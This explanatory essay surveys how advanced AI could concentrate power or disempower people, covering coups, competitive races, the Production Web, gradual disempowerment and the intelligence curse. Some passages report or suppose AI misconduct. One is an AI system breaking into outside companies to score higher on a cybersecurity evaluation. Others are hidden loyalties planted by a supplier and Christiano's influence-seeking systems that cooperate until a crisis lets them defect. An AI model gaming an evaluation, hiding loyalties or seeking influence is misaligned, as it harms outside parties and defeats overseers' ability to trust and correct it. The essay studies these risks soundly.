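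Anthropic also had some influence through training, which the Pentagon said it feared. An official's memorandum warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party". This is the hidden-loyalty argument, with the supplier as the one planting the loyalty. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That is a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it doesn't solve the general problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. However, Anthropic's own tests failed to reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could be, and a deliberately hidden loyalty might be harder to find.

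The courts have disagreed about the designation, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The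 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Many people who dislike the designation would still object to a company limiting what an elected government may lawfully do with its army. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this objection on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and argues that such limits create operational uncertainty. A company's directors do have a weaker claim than a government to set military policy. But the word "lawful" is little help during a coup, because the person giving the orders also says they are legal, and the courts may take months to disagree.

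The government could influence companies' incentives by offering contracts and threatening exclusion, and it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic this, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Alpha unit's refusal mattered in 1991 because the plotters could not replace it overnight. Anthropic's refusal hindered the Pentagon less, since the department had given itself 180 days to remove Claude and could buy from another company.

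### Whether a coup would still need people

Besides labour, new rulers need the public, the courts and officials to treat them as a government, or at least to obey them. In March 1920, troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin almost unopposed, but civil servants refused to cooperate, a general strike stopped the city's services, and Kapp gave up within days. On this view, a plotter with a highly capable AI system would also need people's cooperation.

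But the strike worked because Berlin could not run without the strikers. Legitimacy protects a government partly by securing people's cooperation. If machines supplied the electricity, paid the pensions and policed the streets, a new ruler could manage with less legitimacy. A president who cancels an election also starts with an army and some legitimacy.

The objection is stronger when it concerns physical force. Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, and software cannot physically occupy streets or buildings. A fully automated coup would be possible only after governments had given machines a large share of that work, which they might never do. Even without that, AI could help a plotter find sympathetic officers, deceive hostile ones or disable their communications, so the plot might need dozens of people instead of thousands.

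Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. The fewer people they involved, the fewer there would be to notice if the systems had aims of their own. By removing human overseers, the plotters could let their coup turn into an AI takeover.

### Whether rivals would prevent one

Several companies sell leading models, and the United States and China watch each other closely, so one group seems unlikely to get far ahead unnoticed. This is a good reason to doubt that any group will gain exclusive access to advanced AI, at least while the leaders stay close. If several groups have comparable systems, each can use its own to detect and resist an attack, though more competitors might also intensify a race.

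Rivalry offers less protection against a head of government who uses loyal systems at home. Competing companies have no armies, and foreign states would hesitate to intervene in a country with nuclear weapons. Competition may even help such a leader, who can replace a supplier that refuses. Rivalry offers partial protection against hidden loyalties. Buying from several independent suppliers would keep one company's plot from reaching every system, but a single compromised system in a critical position could still do a lot of damage.

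The Pentagon dispute suggests that checks inside a country may matter more. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. Former military leaders and 149 former judges also filed in its support, and one court ruled against the government. These are encouraging signs of how institutions respond to pressure, but the dispute did not involve an attempted coup, and courts rely on other people to carry out their rulings.

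### The plotter and the conditions for a plot

A coup requires somebody to intend it, so this account is agency-centred. If the plotter had different motives, that particular coup would not happen. Power could also become concentrated among a few people without any plot.

As with the five laboratories, though, the total risk can depend on much more than one agent. If 20 people each had an independent 1% chance of seizing power over the next decade, replacing one of them with someone who would never do so would lower the risk of a coup only from 18% to 17%. Halving everyone's chance, perhaps by requiring human consent at several points in the military chain of command, would lower it to about 10%.

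How many people are in a position to seize power, and how much help they would need, depends on how far armies automate and how many organisations have the best AI. Competition between companies and between states largely determines both, and most of their leaders do not want to stage a coup.

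## How competition can drive events that no participant chose

Competition can produce results that all the competitors dislike. Andrew Critch explained how this might happen with AI in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. RAAPs are processes that tend to unfold whichever agents carry out the steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because, if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front, since whoever does takes more care over the route and the others follow. Critch adds that it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. He suspects that some risks from AI are similar, in that correcting or shutting down one AI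 system or company would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate.

### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Competing technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and firms that still rely on human decisions fall behind. Automated companies in construction, property, utilities and raw materials begin to trade mostly with one another. One of them adapts the management software to do engineering, including improving the software itself. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

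People have little reason to object at first, because goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Courts can't do much, since harm to consumers is hard to prove when prices keep falling. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

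Critch then retells the story with different actors in the roles. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers automate theirs. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax these demands to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either copy them or lose influence. In a faster version, software organisations that broker deals for a share of the profits come to dominate the economy within a year or two.

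In every version, firms face the same pressure to produce more, faster and at lower cost. Automation increases and human control declines. Banks, courts and governments fail to keep up, and the ending is the same whichever fails first.

Critch wrote the endings to be similar, so their similarity is not evidence that any of this will happen. The retellings isolate the most important assumption, which is that any firm, bank or country that holds back falls behind and nobody can change this for all of them at once. The companies' software also ends up with aims that its owners don't share, and critics such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano think that is the real problem.

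### Competition as a control loop

Critch argues that if a process is robust, there is probably a control loop that keeps it going. A simple example is a thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever a room gets too cold. On the way to the restaurant, the straggler's wish to eat with friends acts as the control loop. In the Production Web, a firm that keeps its human managers is slower and more expensive than its rivals, so it loses business until it automates or closes, even if nobody wants an automated economy.

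The strength of the loop depends on how much automation helps. Suppose fully automated firms start with 1% of an industry's output, and the other firms grow by 5% a year. The automated firms will take 99 years to reach half of the output if they grow by 10% a year, but only 13 years if they grow by 50%. Governments have often managed to respond to changes that took a century, so supporting the story requires evidence that removing people gives firms a large advantage, as well as evidence that firms compete.

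Critch gives two descriptions of the catastrophe. In the agent-focused one, many agents destroyed humanity together, and each played a significant part without being the main cause. In the agent-agnostic one, competition to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and eventually drove them extinct. He compares the two to chemistry and biology, which can describe the same human body without contradicting each other.

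As a remedy, the agent-focused description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising or killing people, while the agent-agnostic one suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that researchers still need to work out what level of pressure is tolerable. He avoids calling the process itself an agent because he thinks that would cause more confusion than it is worth.

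### The Flash War

Critch's second story applies the idea to war. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, and the malfunction misleads them. In both versions, each country responds to the threat of annihilation by threatening the same.

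But the outcome can depend on who is involved. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. Another officer might have passed it on. Critch claims only that the steps of such a process are "somewhat agnostic" about who carries them out, and he accepts that more reliable detectors would make a flash war less likely. But Petrov had minutes to question the warning. Two automated systems reacting to each other might not give anyone that long, a problem that the sociologist Charles Perrow studied as "tight coupling".

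### Moloch and the polluted lake

The Production Web reminded several of Critch's colleagues of Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the miseries of modern life on an ancient god. He asked, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He explains that imagining the system as an agent makes it easier to see how little it resembles one, and that nobody literally blames a demon (reproduced in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

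Alexander describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing another. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other farmer faces the same choice, and if they all switch off their filters, the pollution costs each farm $1,000 a month and none of them earns anything.

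Alexander doubts that a strict government could escape such traps for long, because it would have to compete with less restrained societies abroad. He hopes instead for what he calls a Gardener, an entity that optimises for human values and is strong enough to overcome the competition. Creating a controlling agent where none exists would bring back the dangers of AI takeovers and coups.

A reply on the blog Nintil argued that Alexander was too pessimistic, and that people might escape the trap if they were 95% selfish instead of 100%. That depends on how much the filter costs. If a farmer valued each dollar of his neighbours' income at five cents, running his filter would be worth about $51 a month to him, so he would run it if it cost $50, but not at its actual cost of $300.

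### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar trap mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

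Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If enmity is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and one of the *n* teams considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. On the other hand, the team already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

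*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. When µ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams choose total safety, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so each gives less weight to what its own AI would do.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With µ still at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

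| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk because losing to a rival is less bad. More surprisingly, knowing where they stand can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead, while teams that don't know where they stand have neither reason.

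Adding teams can reduce the danger. If µ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The result is a poor argument for secrecy, because these teams choose once and can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The economists Fudenberg and Koh have since modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance. Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that they find hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

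*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants had little to lose compared with a company or a country, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

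### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, one competitor, Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

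Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed by the pause. In their modelling, it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At that rate, pausing for two or three weeks postpones those capabilities by about one day.

The estimate is so low partly because it assumes other research and development continues. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments, improve later stages of training and use existing models to speed up their work. When pretraining starts, they may have better methods than they would have had in November.

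Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and the same logic applies. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research continues during such a wait because researchers can still use the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

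All these figures depend on the group's view of how AI progress works. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If progress depends more on large pretraining runs than their model assumes, six weeks would matter more.

The estimate of two to three days also measures only time. Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and it could do that without delaying dangerous capabilities at all. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, but the estimate covers only the pretraining pause.

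It also does not include the reaction of rivals, who might copy Anthropic or try to overtake it. Gan models both possibilities. In his model, three laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. If only one of them slows to that pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

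Rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the commercial prize for leading the market. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on that boundary, so a small slowdown produces no reaction. He took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of competition to match, so none of this is independent evidence of how fast companies will race. The model does suggest that even the direction of rivals' response is uncertain.

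So far, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has shown some interest in cooperating. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they were better able to understand and monitor their systems. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies rarely share such data, but exchanging it is a much smaller sacrifice than keeping to a limit would be. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea of common limits but warn that developers could find ways around a limit based on pretraining loss.

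Competition has not made restraint impossible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training in the summer after an AI system broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its announcement either. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic's current products stayed on sale.

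### When competition makes products safer

Companies can also compete to be safer than one another. Critch says that not all robust agent-agnostic processes are bad, and he cites Will Hunt's work on historical races to the top as well as to the bottom.

Flying became far safer over several decades in which airlines and manufacturers competed hard, because crashes frighten passengers and prompt investigations. Yet Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, at enormous cost to Boeing. Competition tends to improve safety when buyers or regulators can recognise a dangerous product and penalise its maker.

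Those conditions hold less strongly for AI. A customer can easily tell whether a model finishes her work, but not whether it might break into a stranger's computer while doing so. Even Anthropic's tests showed little difference between the two versions of Mythos 5.

Anthropic has long tried to start a race to the top by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei still defended that strategy but concluded that it was no longer enough and that companies had to slow down. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone and asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing everyone down together.

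Companies have a motive for saying that they can't stop unless everyone does, just as Moltke had a motive for telling the Kaiser that his plans could not change. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine and says he thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against that, but only modest evidence if it really lasted just a few days.

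Regulation can change the incentives for everyone at once. On the polluted lake, a fine of $300 a month for switching off a filter would be enough to keep the filters on, because a farmer who switched his off would earn $699 instead of $700. But the rule has to cover the right behaviour. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, requiring all three laboratories to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories did not respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

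A limit on speed would be harder to enforce, since each company would need to know that the others were obeying it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of occasional decisions to slow down. A national limit would also leave foreign competitors free to continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent because it restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, giving them a commercial reason to join.

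## How people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state

Critch's Production Web ends with automated companies using up the water and oxygen that people need. People could lose influence over companies and governments long before that, and much more quietly, if they have it mainly because those institutions need their work. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes six claims:

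1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
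4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

All this could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

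The sixth claim depends partly on values. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose profile of the problem is also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people might flourish in a society run by benevolent AI. It is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is. A loss of influence could also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Even then, they might keep their formal authority. For example, a parliament could go on passing laws that had no effect on how AI systems ran the country.

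### Explicit and implicit influence

Suppose a city employs bus drivers. The drivers have explicit influence because they can vote in city elections and go on strike. They also have implicit influence, because the buses stop if too many of them fall ill, move away or find better jobs. This gives the city a reason to pay them decently and care whether they can afford the rent, even if no driver complains. If self-driving buses replaced them, the drivers would keep their votes, but they could no longer stop the buses by striking, and the city would have one less reason to care whether they could afford to live there.

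Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence does most of the work. Elections are occasional, while officials, judges and police officers use their own judgement every day about how to apply the rules. Autocrats who never face a fair election still need people to collect taxes and guard prisons. Explicit influence often depends on the implicit kind, too, since a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold. (Shopping falls between the two. Avoiding a company on principle is explicit, while buying the coffee you like is mostly implicit.)

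They admit that this is hard to see, because nobody has ever observed a society that could do without human work. It is hard to test for the same reason.

Historically, people whose labour was needed have not always had influence. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people and used force to get it. After the Black Death made workers scarce, wages rose in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe bound peasants more tightly to the land. Work gives people influence mainly when they can refuse to do it, and laws and votes help protect that ability. Explicit influence may therefore matter more than the argument implies.

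### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues retrieved in December 2024. Consumer demand therefore determines most of what companies produce, and consumers can pay for it mainly because companies need them as workers.

The paper describes labour's share of income as remarkably stable for over a century. This slightly overstates its stability, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for non-farm businesses has fallen from about 63% in 2000 to well under 60%. Most of that decline came before modern AI, so a falling labour share is not by itself evidence that AI is displacing people.

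Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI could be different because it may be able to do the new tasks too. Somebody using a calculator has to know which sum to do, but AI systems can increasingly work that out as well. Wages might give little warning of the change. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

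Firms face several pressures to automate besides competition. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, but training a person takes years. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage and follow safety rules, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI. If students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and firms that can't find accountants will have another reason to automate.

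Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger while labour's share falls from 60% to 12%. Workers as a group would earn twice as much as before, but far more of what the economy produces would be for somebody or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but lose their say over where resources go.

Absolute disempowerment means struggling to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. If workers' incomes doubled but AI companies' demand for land and energy tripled the price of necessities, workers who spent everything on necessities could buy a third less than before, even if entertainment were almost free.

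People could live on shares or government payments instead of wages. But owning capital may not preserve their influence for long when the economy is changing quickly. The paper cites the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, values and customs as well as art and media, and compare its development to evolution. Ideas compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people, which limited the harm they could do. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

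AI systems can create, recommend and respond to cultural material, so an idea could spread among them without benefiting any person. A mostly harmless early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those accounts became part of later models' training data. Even Llama 3.1, a model from another company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

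People have good reasons to let AI into their cultural lives. An AI companion is patient and available at any hour, and AI can tailor a story or lesson to one person very cheaply. Once many people's conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who avoids it also misses what their friends are talking about. Society took decades to learn to be wary of spam and addictive feeds, and people may have much less time to learn similar habits for AI.

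The paper illustrates relative disempowerment in culture with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art could likewise flourish even as it matters less. In absolute disempowerment, an ideology that harms people could keep spreading because it no longer needs living human followers, or AI systems could use people in cultural battles that those people barely understand.

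The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to assess because culture shapes what people want. People might be quite content with tastes that AI had given them, and someone would then have to decide whether culture should serve their old preferences or their new ones.

### The state

Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

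AI could weaken the ties between the state and its citizens. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. The possibility of refusal matters even when nobody is plotting a coup, because ministers who expect it will avoid some policies. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, the law could become so complicated that citizens would need another AI system to understand their rights.

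Rulers may replace human officials with AI to save money and keep up with rival states. They may also like having officials who don't take bribes or build their own following.

Relative disempowerment might look like good government. Crime falls, services improve and elections take place on schedule, but ministers choose between options that AI advisers prepare, and protests achieve little because the police can predict and contain them. Under absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats its citizens as a security risk.

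### How one loss leads to another

The economy, culture and the state can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies, but the same connections can also spread damage from one to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

A policy that protects people in one area can reduce their influence in another. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but they would depend on the government's payments, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. A minister who disliked a protest could threaten to stop the payments. Similarly, a state with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have more power over what they read.

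The one-agent test gives much the same result here as for the Production Web. If one firm keeps its staff, or one country gives up the economic benefits of AI, others can overtake it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think national limits on AI would mostly delay the loss of human influence unless countries coordinated them.

The argument holds only if people keep losing influence for years without effective resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and some critics also expect well-aligned AI to help people stop this loss of influence. An interruption could itself be dangerous if people already depended on the systems that failed.

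### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result will show whether you succeeded.

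Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime, or it can discourage people from reporting it. For a while people notice such tricks and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct unaided, and the AI they use to make corrections also pursues a measurable goal. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

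The fourth claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is close to this but gives a different cause. Christiano described what might happen if developers failed at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift even if every system followed its instructions.

The second half of Christiano's post, "going out with a bang", is closer to the takeover argument. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as good behaviour gains them more of it. During a war or a major cyberattack, when people were least able to recover, many of these systems could stop cooperating at the same time.

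### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people generate taxes and profits, and they can threaten those institutions' hold on power. If AI does the work, the first reason largely disappears. A government that earned nothing from educated workers, for example, would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

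The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its revenue from such resources a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

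One proposal is to track where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue and about 30% of Norway's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. But revenue shares alone can't show whether a government has stopped looking after its people. Norway's and Congo's shares are almost the same, yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which probably explains much of the difference.

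Drago and Laine also quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare two autocracies that were desperately poor in the 1970s.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

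Oman's government expanded public services rapidly, while Equatorial Guinea's president and his small circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, lists Oman among the resource states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That description is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog think policy depends on the threats rulers see to their own survival. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. If this explanation is right, Oman is less reassuring about AI than it first looks, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a rebellion. The second of Drago and Laine's reasons for looking after people would then weaken along with the first.

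Researchers also disagree about whether natural resources damage democracy at all. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did have this effect from about 1980, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to keep more of the profits. If they are right, the closest parallel in AI would be a government that directly takes a large share of the income.

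The resource evidence supports the existence of a risk but doesn't establish a general rule. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts that technology strongly shapes societies and thinks it unwise to rely on rulers' kindness once they don't need people's labour. But keller also argues that societies can resist incentives for a long time, as the Amish have, and that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Canada and India both left the British Empire, but only India's independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

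### Early measurements

Hiring may be one of the first things affected. In April 2025, Drago and Laine predicted that firms would stop recruiting junior office staff before dismissing anyone, and that automation would then move up towards senior managers.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while that share barely changed across the wider economy.

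The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends heavily on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, estimated it at roughly 3 million by extending the 1.9% annual growth of 2015–19. Those were good years, whereas a trend that starts in 2005 includes the financial crisis.

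Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that white-collar industries have also kept increasing their output while employing fewer people. The argument predicts this pattern, but an ordinary rise in productivity can produce it too.

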